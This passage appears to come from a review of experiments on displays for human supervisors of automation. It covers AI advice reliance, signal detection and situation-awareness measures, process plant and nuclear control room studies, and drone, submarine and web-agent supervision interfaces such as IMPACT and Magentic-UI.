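| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

People preferred having the AI and found the task easier with it, but when the AI was wrong, they did much worse than people who had no AI. This problem is hard to see in the results for all meals because the AI was usually right. The two kinds of AI design also look equally good in those results, although people with the delayed suggestions found the right ingredient over three times as often when the AI was wrong.

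The evidence that people dislike the safer designs is weaker. Participants rated these designs as more complex, but the differences in preference and trust were too small to be reliable. Across participants, however, higher preference and trust were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

Trained supervisors would probably do better than these participants, but they too can save effort by accepting a suggestion without checking it. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A low workload rating may therefore mean that a display makes checking easy, or that the supervisor has stopped checking.

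Users' opinions are more informative when the questions are about the work. *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) adapts a scale that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Users first judge whether they can complete the mission safely and whether the display helps. They then choose the description that best fits the display's main fault, from missing critical information to minor matters of taste. Sixty students tried the scale after supervising simulated vehicles. 86% said it helped them identify faults in the display, and 32% said they could not have identified them without it.

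User feedback is an inexpensive way to improve a prototype, but people cannot report a problem they never noticed. Donmez and colleagues describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which lost its satellite position signal soon after leaving Bermuda in 1995. The navigation system switched to estimating the ship's position, and showed this only with a very small indicator on a cluttered display. The crew did not notice before the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 35 hours into the voyage. If asked halfway through the voyage, they might well have given the display a very high rating.

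### Detection, response time and correct resolution

The most direct way to measure oversight is to put known faults into a simulation and record how many the supervisor detects, how long detection takes and how the supervisor responds.

Researchers should measure response time from when the first sign of a fault becomes available, because a display's advantage may be that it reveals the fault before an alarm does. They also have to account for people who never respond. Suppose all ten users of one display notice a fault in a drone, taking 40 seconds on average, while only five of the ten users of another notice it, taking 20 seconds on average. The second display has the better average response time, but half its users missed the fault. Speed also matters less when more time is available. If the drone can fly safely for another five minutes, saving 20 seconds is much less important than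 noticing the fault at all.

To score whether supervisors resolved each fault, researchers can have experts agree before the test on which responses are acceptable. A fault may have several acceptable responses, such as landing at once or taking a shorter route. Without this step, researchers may count any quick action as a success.

When a supervisor fails, designers also need to know why. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must also be able and allowed to act, and a workable action must exist. The WK050 crew, for example, had the information but did not notice it.

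### Signal detection

A supervisor can catch more faults by intervening more often. Signal detection theory distinguishes this greater readiness to intervene from a better ability to tell faults from harmless events. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

A hit is an intervention in response to a real fault, and a false alarm is an intervention when nothing is wrong. The measure of discrimination is:

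d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell faults from harmless events at all.

The table compares a hypothetical old display with two possible replacements. It also includes the criterion, c, which is minus the average of the two z values. A more negative c means the person intervenes on weaker evidence.

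| | Old display | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| False alarms | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| d' | 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 | 1.75 − (−0.36) = 2.11 | 1.75 − (−0.84) = 2.59 |
| c | −0.22 | −0.70 | −0.45 |

With replacement A, supervisors catch more faults but are no better at telling faults from normal operation. A manager could probably get the same result by keeping the old display and telling supervisors to be more cautious. Replacement B makes supervisors better at telling the two apart.

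Replacement A may still be worthwhile. Suppose supervisors judge 1,000 events, of which 50 are real faults. With Replacement A, they catch 48 of the faults instead of 45, but their needless interventions rise from 190 to 342, which is about 51 more for each additional fault caught. That increase is acceptable if the fault would crash a drone into a crowd and an intervention causes only a short delay, but not if the fault would only make a parcel late.

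More information can also shift the threshold for rejecting a recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models that check recommendations. The models were more likely to reject a recommendation when they received a more detailed account of how it had been produced, even when it was correct. The experiment did not test human supervisors, but it shows why researchers should report false alarms (correct recommendations that were rejected) along with the errors caught.

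The formula assumes that the evidence for faults and for harmless events follows bell curves of equal width. It has no finite value if someone catches every fault, and it leaves out time. In continuous monitoring, researchers must also decide what counts as one harmless event, since hours may pass without anything for the supervisor to judge.

### Reliance on correct and incorrect automation

The same calculation works for advice. Rejecting wrong advice is a hit, and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. Researchers need both rates, because overall accuracy can be very misleading when the automation is usually right.

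Trust questionnaires cannot replace these rates. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it chose the wrong ingredient, but not reliably more likely to follow it when it chose the right one.

### Measuring situation awareness and workload

To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask questions with known answers. They might test a drone supervisor's perception by asking which drone's engine is hottest, understanding by asking whether that drone can finish its delivery, and projection by asking whether the engine will reach its temperature limit within five minutes.

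Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and concluded that this technique may be the best available. It detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures may overstate how well the technique works, since journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. Asking questions while the simulation keeps running detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. It also lets people look up answers on the screen or wait for a quiet moment to reply.

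Self-ratings of awareness are much easier to collect than answers to factual questions, but most studies found no significant correlation between the two. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. The scale that Schrank and colleagues used for their remote-assistance workplace subtracts the demands on a person's attention from the score, so adding a memory task could lower the score of someone who knew just as much about the road as before.

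Factual questions can also be unfair, because a team that writes questions about its own display may ask only about things the display shows well. It would be better for someone else to write the questions from a task analysis, before seeing either design.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which supervisors rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers can also measure how much capacity the main task leaves free by testing how well supervisors do a second task at the same time. Neither method shows whether supervisors use their free capacity to look for faults.

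### Situation awareness and task performance

Designers want supervisors to be aware of the situation mainly because awareness should improve their performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Its 265 effect sizes, which measure the strength of a relationship, cover both this association and those between awareness and seven factors that might influence it. The type of task had the strongest association with awareness.

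An earlier meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) was less encouraging. It combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means that differences in awareness account for only about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may matter a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others.

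A test of a display has to measure performance as well as awareness, because neither average shows that a display which improves awareness will also improve performance. Skilled people may be both more aware and better at the task, and an easy task may improve both awareness and performance. Good performance could also make the situation easier to follow, because fewer things go wrong. Even if awareness helps performance, a display that increases awareness may take too much attention from other work, as the table of changes may have done in the experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues.

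### What a fair test requires

When a company compares a user-centred display for drone supervisors with an engineering-led one, both should have access to the same sensor data, and the engineering-led display should be good enough that competent engineers would be willing to sell it. Otherwise the user-centred display might perform better only because the other was carelessly designed or had less information.

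Both groups need equal training, and enough of it to use their displays well. Equal hours may still favour a conventional display if participants have used similar ones for years. Instructions also affect performance. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people checked information that an AI had extracted, and how well they detected errors depended on both what they learned beforehand and the screen's design.

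Participants should be qualified for the job, and their tasks should be realistic. Tests with students can show whether a symbol is easy to see, but an experienced supervisor may know which reading to doubt and what to check next. Even professionals may reveal little in a simplified task, as Jamieson and Skraaning would expect.

Some faults should be rare and ones that neither design team foresaw. Someone outside both teams could choose them once the designs are final. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* shows why the choice of events can matter. In surprising driving situations, explanations improved perception by about 1.3 standard deviations, understanding by 1.0 and projection by 0.6. In ordinary situations they made no reliable difference, so a test of routine driving would have missed the benefit.

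The automation in a test should also make mistakes, including false alarms, missed faults and bad recommendations. Otherwise supervisors can do well by accepting everything. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that every high-risk application needs a test of whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice.

Rare faults make a test realistic but provide little data. Suppose 20 people use each of two displays, and each person meets one unexpected fault. If 16 people notice it with one display and 12 with the other, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in five even if the displays were equally good. Researchers can recruit more people or run more sessions, but they cannot simply add many more faults, because participants would start to expect them.

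### Testing a product and testing a process

A fair test of two displays shows which one is better, but not whether user-centred design made it better. If the user-centred display does better, the reason may be that its team had a more talented designer, more time or a lucky idea. To test the design process, researchers would have to assign several comparable teams to each approach and give them all the same job, budget and deadline.

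Suppose six teams follow each of two design processes, and 20 supervisors test each of the 12 resulting displays. The 240 supervisors would provide a lot of information about the displays, but the comparison between processes would still depend on only 12 design projects, however many supervisors were recruited.

Such an experiment would be expensive, and a company that needs one good display has little reason to pay for twelve. Researchers can instead review comparisons of individual products from many fields. If displays from user-centred projects usually outperform competently designed alternatives, including in tests run by people other than their inventors, the design process is probably part of the reason.

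## Controlled comparisons in process plants and nuclear control rooms

Companies that run chemical plants and nuclear reactors train their operators on detailed simulators. Researchers can use the same simulators to test displays with professional operators, and with faults too dangerous to cause in a real plant. These experiments provide some of the strongest evidence on whether a display designed around the operators' work, or around the physical process they control, is better than a conventional mimic display.

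### The ethylene plant study

In 1993 and 1994 a team from Honeywell, which makes control systems, visited five plants in North America and Europe to find out why operators struggled when a process went wrong. Bullemer and Reising write in *Managing Human Reliability* that operators found it tedious to call up a trend graph, and that staff missed the plant overview the old wall panels had given them. The visits led several companies to form the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a Honeywell-led research group that developed displays to address these problems.

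One member, NOVA Chemicals, installed such a display in an ethylene plant it opened in Alberta in 2000. Its two older ethylene plants on the same site, from 1979 and 1982, kept conventional mimics. In 2004 NOVA and the consortium compared the two designs. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) reports the results.

The conventional display had one window on each screen and used many colours for normal information, such as green for a valve in automatic mode. The new one kept an overview of the whole area in sight, with more detailed views of the equipment below it, and used colour mainly for abnormal conditions. When an operator selected any reading, its trend appeared immediately beside it.

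Twenty-one operators volunteered for the study, according to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006). Eleven used the consortium's design and ten used the conventional one. All had several years' experience with their own display and worked on their own plant's simulator. Training coordinators from the two plants prepared matching faults based on past incidents at the site.

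| | Conventional display | Consortium display |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to deal with an upset | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Upsets dealt with successfully | 70.0% | 95.5% |
| Upsets detected before the first alarm | 10.0% | 47.7% |

These are large differences between groups of experienced professionals. Operators with the new display took 41% less time, and their times varied much less. They also noticed almost half the upsets before an alarm sounded, which suggests the display made proactive monitoring easier. Errington and colleagues used an 80% confidence level, which is less strict than the usual 95%, but the difference in time is also significant at 95%.

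Each operator faced nine upsets, but the published times cover only four of them. The success percentages also fit four upsets per person, with 28 successes in 40 attempts on the conventional display and 42 in 44 on the new one. The paper does not explain the choice of these four, and the new display's advantage might be smaller across all nine.

A more serious problem is that the two groups had different plants as well as different displays. The newer plant may have been easier to control, and its operators had trained extensively on simulators before it opened. The researchers tested everyone's knowledge and recorded their experience, and Chemical Processing describes the groups as equally skilled. A difference in ability is therefore a less likely explanation, but the difference between the plants could still have affected the results. Running both displays on a simulator of the same plant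 would have removed that difference, although one group would then have had to learn an unfamiliar display.

The people who ran the study also had an interest in the result. The consortium and NOVA paid for the study, NOVA had already installed the display, and the lead author worked for a consultancy that helps the consortium develop its designs. An independent replication would be valuable, especially because the reported effect is so large.

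The study team combined the results with the plant's records of past incidents and their costs, and estimated that the new display could save about $800,000 a year. Vatn and colleagues found this kind of calculation lacking elsewhere. However, the estimate assumes that the display caused the measured advantage, and neither account of the study gives the cost of developing the display.

Few companies have followed NOVA's example. Looking back after about 20 years of the consortium's work, Bullemer and Reising found that designers still tended to copy engineering drawings onto the screen. Companies that replaced an old control system often reproduced its displays, and some doubted that their control systems could support the new designs.

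Even a very good display would address only some of the causes of accidents. The consortium analysed reports on 42 major accidents and other safety incidents in the process industries and identified 964 causes. Inadequate displays made up 40 of these, or about 4%, while weaknesses in management systems made up 29%. The true share of inadequate displays may be higher, because accident investigators can easily blame an operator for missing something that the screen made hard to see.

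### Ecological displays in a nuclear control room

An ecological interface is a display that designers derive from a work domain analysis, so that operators can see directly how the system's purposes and physical laws constrain it. For the drone with the overheating engine, it would show the balance between heat produced and heat removed.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested this approach in a full simulator of a boiling water reactor. Six licensed crews from an identical plant took part. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern six people. Each of them used three kinds of display:

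- **Traditional displays** were computer versions of the wall panels in the real plant.
- **Advanced displays** kept the mimic diagrams but added small trend graphs and other graphics where experts on the process thought they would be useful.
- **Ecological displays** came from the work domain analysis. Operators still used the traditional displays for the rest of the plant.

The advanced displays make this a demanding comparison, since they were a serious attempt to improve the mimic.

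Each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of them, and in the other three the operators had to work out a solution themselves. In every scenario, the operators monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the fault. Experts had listed the best responses beforehand, and one of them watched the operators and awarded points.

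| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault covered by procedures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Fault not covered by procedures | Ecological displays better | No clear difference |

The ecological displays therefore helped in one of the four situations, one where Vicente's argument predicts an advantage. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed situation awareness in the nuclear simulator. The ecological displays had an advantage in scenarios the plant was not designed for, but not when operators could rely on procedures.

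Lau and colleagues had also expected the displays to help operators deal with unfamiliar faults after the alarm. They suggest that this did not happen because much of the work at that stage was carrying out decisions, and all three displays had the same controls for that. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

With only six operators, the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits in the other three situations. The advantage it did find is also uncertain, since it comes from a statistical interaction that accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores after adjusting for differences in workload. The expert who awarded the points presumably knew which display each operator was using. But operators had about seven hours of training for the experiment and years of experience with their own plant's panels, which probably put the ecological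 displays at a disadvantage.

*Designing for Adaptation* points out that earlier experiments consistently favoured ecological displays in unfamiliar scenarios, but could not show whether the displays helped people adapt to the unexpected or were just better in general. Suppose operators score 80 on familiar faults and 60 on unfamiliar ones with a mimic, and 90 and 70 with an ecological display. The ecological display is better, but performance falls by 20 points with both. To show that it helps with novelty in particular, its advantage has to be larger for unfamiliar faults. Lau and colleagues found such a pattern, though only before the first alarm.

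### Six months of practice

Most experiments last a few hours or days, so a new display's advantage might last only until people learn to cope with the old one. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a study from the 1990s that tested this by having people use their displays for six months. Participants used either an ecological display or one based on an engineering drawing to control a simulated system that pumped and heated water. They started the system up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. At the end, each group switched to the other group's display.

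Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente published the results on skill acquisition in 1996. On normal tasks, the groups took about the same time on average, but people with the conventional display were less consistent and, even after months of practice, occasionally took about twice as long as usual. Only six people took part, and individual differences can matter a great deal in such small groups.

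*Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* (Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for novice pilots learning to control the speed and flight path of a simulated aircraft. Those with an ecological display performed better at first and more consistently than the others, without reporting more effort, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the level they eventually reached.

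In routine work, practice can therefore make up for much of a display's weakness, but supervisors get little practice at emergencies. Consistency is particularly valuable in supervision because an operator who is usually quick but occasionally takes twice as long may have a good average and still respond too late in an emergency.

### Systems governed by physical laws

Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, reviewed more than 30 years of research on the approach. They concluded that it had been "remarkably successful" in improving performance where physical laws govern the system, as in process control. Researchers had largely ignored tasks that depend mainly on people's intentions, such as searching for information, and had rarely studied displays that use sound or touch.

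A simple tank illustrates the reason for the success in process control. If 100 litres a minute flow in and 90 flow out, the level should rise. If it stays the same, either 10 litres a minute are escaping somewhere or a sensor is wrong. An operator who can compare these quantities on the screen does not need an alarm for every possible leak.

For work driven by intentions, the main problem is that there is little evidence, not that ecological displays have failed. *Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments that demonstrated the value of these displays. Eight of the papers it cites concern process control, but only one each concerns information retrieval, neonatal intensive care, network management, aviation, and military command and control. The military paper is by Bennett and colleagues, so Bennett contributes to the field as well as reviewing it. The 2019 review also examined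 only selected studies, and a systematic search for all relevant experiments might find more mixed results.

Many supervisors have to consider both physical limits and what people want. A drone's remaining energy and the energy it needs to get home obey physical laws, so a designer can show both on one scale and let the supervisor see the margin. Whether a delivery is still worth making depends on what the customer wants. The evidence from process plants is a good reason to try an ecological display for the energy margin, but it is little help in designing support for the decision about the delivery.

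### Three overview displays

A work domain analysis helps designers decide what to show, but they still have to choose a format. In *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, Vargas (2015) compared three formats for an overview of an oil refining process. Separate teams from the consortium's member companies had designed the formats using the same work domain analysis.

- **Calm Water** shows a healthy plant as a flat line. Readings that move away from normal appear as peaks or valleys with coloured tags.
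- **Heat Map** gives each reading a strip that shows its last six minutes, in red when it is too high and blue when it is too low.
- **Visual Thesaurus** uses small gauges with different shapes for temperature, pressure, flow and level. A coloured outline appears when a reading is abnormal.

The participants were 48 control room operators at a Sasol plant in South Africa, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Sixteen used each display. In scenarios lasting about nine minutes, the operators had to click a button for every reading that changed between normal, abnormal and alarm, while monitoring an unrelated system on another computer.

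| | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Response time | 27 seconds | 29 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Score for monitoring the other system (out of 100) | 58 | 44 | 52 |
| Correct answers about the state of the plant | 33% | 40% | 42% |

Operators detected reliably more changes with Calm Water than with either alternative, and responded reliably more slowly with Visual Thesaurus. On the other system, the only reliable difference was between Calm Water and Heat Map. Differences in plant awareness were too small to be reliable. Vargas reports that awareness improved with practice only for Visual Thesaurus, but the averages in the thesis show a larger improvement for Calm Water, from 23% to 44%.

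Calm Water may have done well because, unlike the other two displays, it bolded the button that the operator had to click when a reading changed. This highlighting has little to do with peaks and valleys, and it would be easy to add to the other displays. Vargas thinks it unlikely that operators simply watched the buttons, but agrees that the buttons probably contributed to the result. An eye tracker could have settled the question, but it did not produce usable data.

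The operators' opinions only partly matched their performance. They generally preferred Calm Water and liked Heat Map least. They also said Visual Thesaurus seemed easier to use, although they responded most slowly with it.

Even with the best display, operators missed almost two-thirds of the changes. These came at a rate of 160 to 313 an hour. Vargas cites earlier research that put the real rate of abnormal events at about three an hour in a normal week and 53 an hour during an upset, so the experiment resembled a severe alarm flood more than everyday monitoring. It also did not record clicks on readings that had not changed, so we cannot tell whether people using Calm Water detected changes better or just clicked more readily.

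The experiment cannot show whether any of the three displays is better than a conventional schematic, because every operator also had a schematic on a second screen and no group used it alone. It does show that displays based on the same analysis can produce quite different results, so a company that has analysed its plant carefully still needs to test the display.

### Whether these experiments support user-centred design

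Ecological designers begin by analysing the system. In principle, an engineer could work out the flows of mass and energy in a plant from drawings and textbooks without ever meeting an operator. Someone could reasonably argue that the success of ecological displays shows the value of good engineering analysis, but not whether interviews, task analysis or repeated tests with users help.

This argument is partly right. The nuclear experiment compared finished displays, and its results would be the same if the designers had never consulted anyone. But ecological designers, unlike those who take the engineering-led approach, start by asking what an operator has to understand to control the process, even if no sensor measures it directly. They then choose graphics that suit human perception. These ideas are also central to user-centred design, so experiments on ecological displays support part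 of it.

The ethylene study is more direct evidence. The consortium started from operators' complaints, and its design addressed two of them, the lost overview and the awkward access to trends. Its earlier prototype also drew on an analysis of tasks in particular scenarios. However, the two plants differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of this design process.

An experiment with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator comes closest to testing what task analysis adds. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) compared the plant's existing displays with two ecological ones, one based only on a work domain analysis and the other also on a task analysis. Operators finished faster and took fewer control actions with either ecological display than with the existing displays. Only those using the display based on both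 analyses also diagnosed faults better and achieved better performance scores.

We would expect this result if the two analyses reveal different operator needs. A companion paper by Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007), *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, describes how the team combined the requirements from both. The result comes from one experiment in one type of plant. It is still better evidence for studying operators' tasks than any comparison between an ecological display and a mimic, because both new displays drew on an analysis of the work domain.

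Lau and colleagues reached a compatible view from the nuclear results. Their ecological displays helped operators notice unfamiliar faults but gave no clear advantage when there was a procedure to follow. The researchers therefore proposed adding explicit support for procedures to ecological displays and testing the combination in both the laboratory and realistic control rooms.

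## Controlled comparisons in the supervision of vehicles and software agents

Process plants are a favourable setting for new displays, because physical laws govern the process and the operators have often done the same job for years. People who supervise vehicles and software agents also have to deal with enemies, customers and unfamiliar websites, and many of them do jobs that barely existed ten years ago. The experiments on their displays are mostly small. Some found clear gains, such as fewer collisions in fog with the boxes. In others, an aid improved one part of the job but was useless or harmful for another.

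### Twelve vehicles and one operator

IMPACT, the US Air Force control station whose operator directs vehicles by calling plays, is a good test of the user-centred sequence because its designers began by studying the work it would support. *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (Behymer, 2017) describes several cognitive task analyses that the team carried out with base-defence experts and operators of uncrewed vehicles. The team then used the principles of ecological interface design to turn the results into displays.

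Eight participants defended a simulated base with 12 vehicles. Each completed four one-hour trials, using both the IMPACT interface and a baseline interface at two levels of mission complexity. They performed better with the IMPACT interface and preferred it.

This result is encouraging, particularly because each trial lasted an hour and involved a whole job rather than a single perceptual task. Everyone used both interfaces, so individual differences matter less than they would with two separate groups. Still, a trial with eight people gives only a rough idea of the size of the advantage, and Behymer belonged to the team that developed IMPACT.

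It is also hard to say what caused the advantage. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a station that combines new displays with software for assigning vehicles, planning routes and recommending actions. The more of this software operators can use only through the new interface, the less a comparison reveals about the displays. The design also used task analyses, ecological principles and play-calling together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even the better interface had faults, and Frost and colleagues later redesigned its task manager because operators could not reach important details quickly enough.

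### Three displays for a submarine

A third interface can make such a comparison more informative. Fay (2023), in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms*, studied sonar operators and target motion analysts. Sonar operators detect other vessels by their sound, which gives a direction but usually no distance. Target motion analysts then estimate each vessel's position, course and speed from how that direction changes over time. Neither group supervises an autonomous vehicle, but both, like drone supervisors, have to understand distant objects through a screen.

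Fay began with a work domain analysis and an analysis of the skills each job requires, and checked the results through interviews and observations at a submarine trainer. The analyses suggested merging the two jobs' screens, reducing the load on working memory and removing cumbersome steps. The resulting ecological interface was called GIST. Participants in the experiment used GIST, contemporary sonar and motion analysis displays, and a "Mashup", which combined existing designs according to user-centred principles.

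GIST was significantly better than the contemporary displays on objective performance, usability and workload. The comparison with the Mashup had a more mixed result:

| | Better interface |
|---|---|
| Working out where other vessels are | GIST |
| Assigning trackers to the sounds of vessels | Mashup |
| Usability, as rated by participants | Mashup |
| Workload, as rated by participants | Mashup |

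GIST was an ecological design, but it also merged two sets of screens, which may have helped whatever principles the designer followed. The experiment also included the Mashup, a less radical design that was easier to use and better for one of the tasks. If the experiment had compared GIST only with the contemporary displays, the results would have seemed to clearly favour ecological design.

Fay inferred that each interface did best at what its design process emphasised. GIST was based on an analysis of the submarine's surroundings, and it helped people locate nearby vessels. This inference is plausible and agrees with the petrochemical experiment in which operators did best with a display based on both work domain and task analysis. However, the study tested only one interface from each process, so a few particular design choices could also explain the differences. Fay proposed combining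 the approaches in future work.

A navy that had to choose between the interfaces now would need to weigh the measures by importance rather than count how many favoured each one. An operator who finds a display pleasant but misjudges another vessel's position may cause a collision, so locating vessels accurately could be worth some extra effort. Lower workload might matter more if the operators are already close to their limit.

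### Cues that depend on where the supervisor looks

Supervisors with several screens can miss a change because they are looking elsewhere. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested software that uses an eye tracker to detect this. For example, if a drone was destroyed and the supervisor did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds, the software added a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box. To avoid clutter, it added nothing if the supervisor was already looking there.

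Twenty-five students, most with military training, each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, in which three computer-simulated operators controlled three drones. They used the same display with and without the cues, and the experimenters interrupted them twice in each trial. Half of the mission score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on how long the mission took, and 15% on reporting late air strikes.

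Scores were reliably higher with the cues, but the improvement appeared only among participants who did the trial without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both trials.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may be most useful to people who already know the task. A simpler explanation is that the cues helped both groups equally and everyone improved with practice. Suppose practice adds six points to anyone's second trial and the cues add six points whenever they are present. People who start without cues then gain 12 points in their second trial. People who start with cues gain six points from practice but lose six when the cues are removed, so their scores stay level. The results fit both explanations, and Jei and colleagues recommend a follow-up in which each group uses only one version.

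The cues did not reliably change how quickly people made their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues cite research in which information that people were not aware of affected their decisions, but acknowledge that this needs testing in complex settings. Participants also spent less time looking at the convoy's health when they had the cues, perhaps because the convoy was in less trouble.

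The experiment compared cues with no cues, so it does not show that the eye tracker was necessary. A cheaper system that displayed every warning might have worked as well, or the extra warnings might have been distracting. People can also look straight at a change without noticing it, in which case software that relies on gaze would withhold a warning they needed.

Jei and colleagues based the cues on attention research and do not report a task analysis with mission commanders. A display can therefore improve performance without such an analysis, though one might have shown which changes commanders most need to know about.

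### A change-detection aid that helped only after interruptions

Drilling rigs and other vessels often have to hold an exact position at sea. A computer controls the thrusters that keep them there, and an operator watches for failures. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, interviewed two experienced operators, who said they looked for changes in key readings, such as thruster power. The researchers therefore designed an aid that put an arrow beside any reading that had recently risen or fallen by more than a set amount.

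In the test, 22 students monitored nine readings, including wind strength, wave height and thruster power. When an alarm sounded, the students had to choose one of six responses, from doing nothing to detaching the vessel. The right choice depended on how many readings had passed their limits or changed abnormally. In half of the scenarios, the students spent about two minutes away from the screen on a different task before the alarm.

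| | Interrupted, no aid | Interrupted, with aid | Not interrupted, no aid | Not interrupted, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 58% | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| Self-rated mental effort (0 to 150) | 79 | 67 | 50 | 53 |

After an interruption, the aid raised accuracy to about the level of people who had never looked away. Correct responses took 24 seconds with the aid, about 2.5 seconds less than without it, but people who had watched throughout without the aid needed only 15 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues explain the remaining delay by dividing recovery into two steps. People first have to remember what they were doing and then find out what has changed, and the arrows help only with the second step.

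People who had not been interrupted already had most of the information the arrows supplied. The students complained that the arrows gave them more to attend to and distracted them from monitoring. The arrows also marked only readings that had changed, so someone who concentrated on them might overlook a reading that was over its limit but had not changed.

The evidence that the aid caused harm is weak. The fall from 80% to 70% amounts to about seven of 66 responses and was not statistically significant. Van der Kleij and colleagues say the aid increased workload for uninterrupted people, but the difference is only three points on a 150-point scale, and they do not report testing it directly. Their conclusion attributes the increase to interrupted people, whose workload fell. It is safer to say that people who were already paying attention found the aid annoying and got no demonstrated benefit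 from it.

This result helps explain why similar tools have done well in some experiments and badly in others. The table of changes harmed performance when Hodgetts and colleagues gave students several tasks under time pressure. In the vessel experiment, the arrows appeared right beside the readings, and the students had only one decision to make. Such an aid probably works best when people have lost track of the situation and have enough time to look at it. van der Kleij and colleagues suggest investigating aids that switch on only when needed, but the software would have to recognise when someone has lost track.

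The interviewed operators had described their strategy correctly. The mistake, if there was one, was assuming that people who look for changes always need help finding them. A task analysis that recorded when operators lose track of the readings, as well as which readings they use, might have led to an aid that appeared only after an interruption.

### Scheduling aids for several drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested scheduling aids with operators of four simulated drones. The operators destroyed more targets by mistake when the automation was set to act unless they overruled it.

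The right to veto probably explains much of this. A busy operator who does nothing delays an action that requires approval, but allows one that goes ahead by default, whether or not it is right. With a veto, operators have to notice a mistake before a deadline, while three other drones may need attention. Ruff and colleagues found that a veto increased workload under time pressure, which fits this explanation.

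A designer could let routine actions proceed by default but require approval for anything irreversible. Developers of software agents have adopted a similar rule.

### Interfaces for software agents

Software agents built on language models can carry out long tasks, such as comparing prices on several websites or adding a feature to a program. Their users have become supervisors, often without any training. Three recent projects studied how people supervise these agents before designing support for them: *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) and *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

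| | Study of users' work | Comparison | Main results concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 people watched while using an agent | 12 people, existing and new displays of an agent's work | Errors found, time and confidence |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 people watched and interviewed | 48 people, checks during a task or only at the end | Time and preference |
| Long and colleagues | 14 developers interviewed | 16 developers, with and without a supervision tool | Tasks finished and users' ratings |

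Only the first project made finding errors its main question, and it had the least encouraging result.

### A usable interface and its missed errors

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype for supervising an agent that browses the web, handles files and runs code. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and run several tasks at once. The agent has to ask for approval before it does anything irreversible. In a test reported in *Magentic-UI* (2025), 12 people with some experience of agents gave the prototype 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and three-quarters agreed that it was easy to use.

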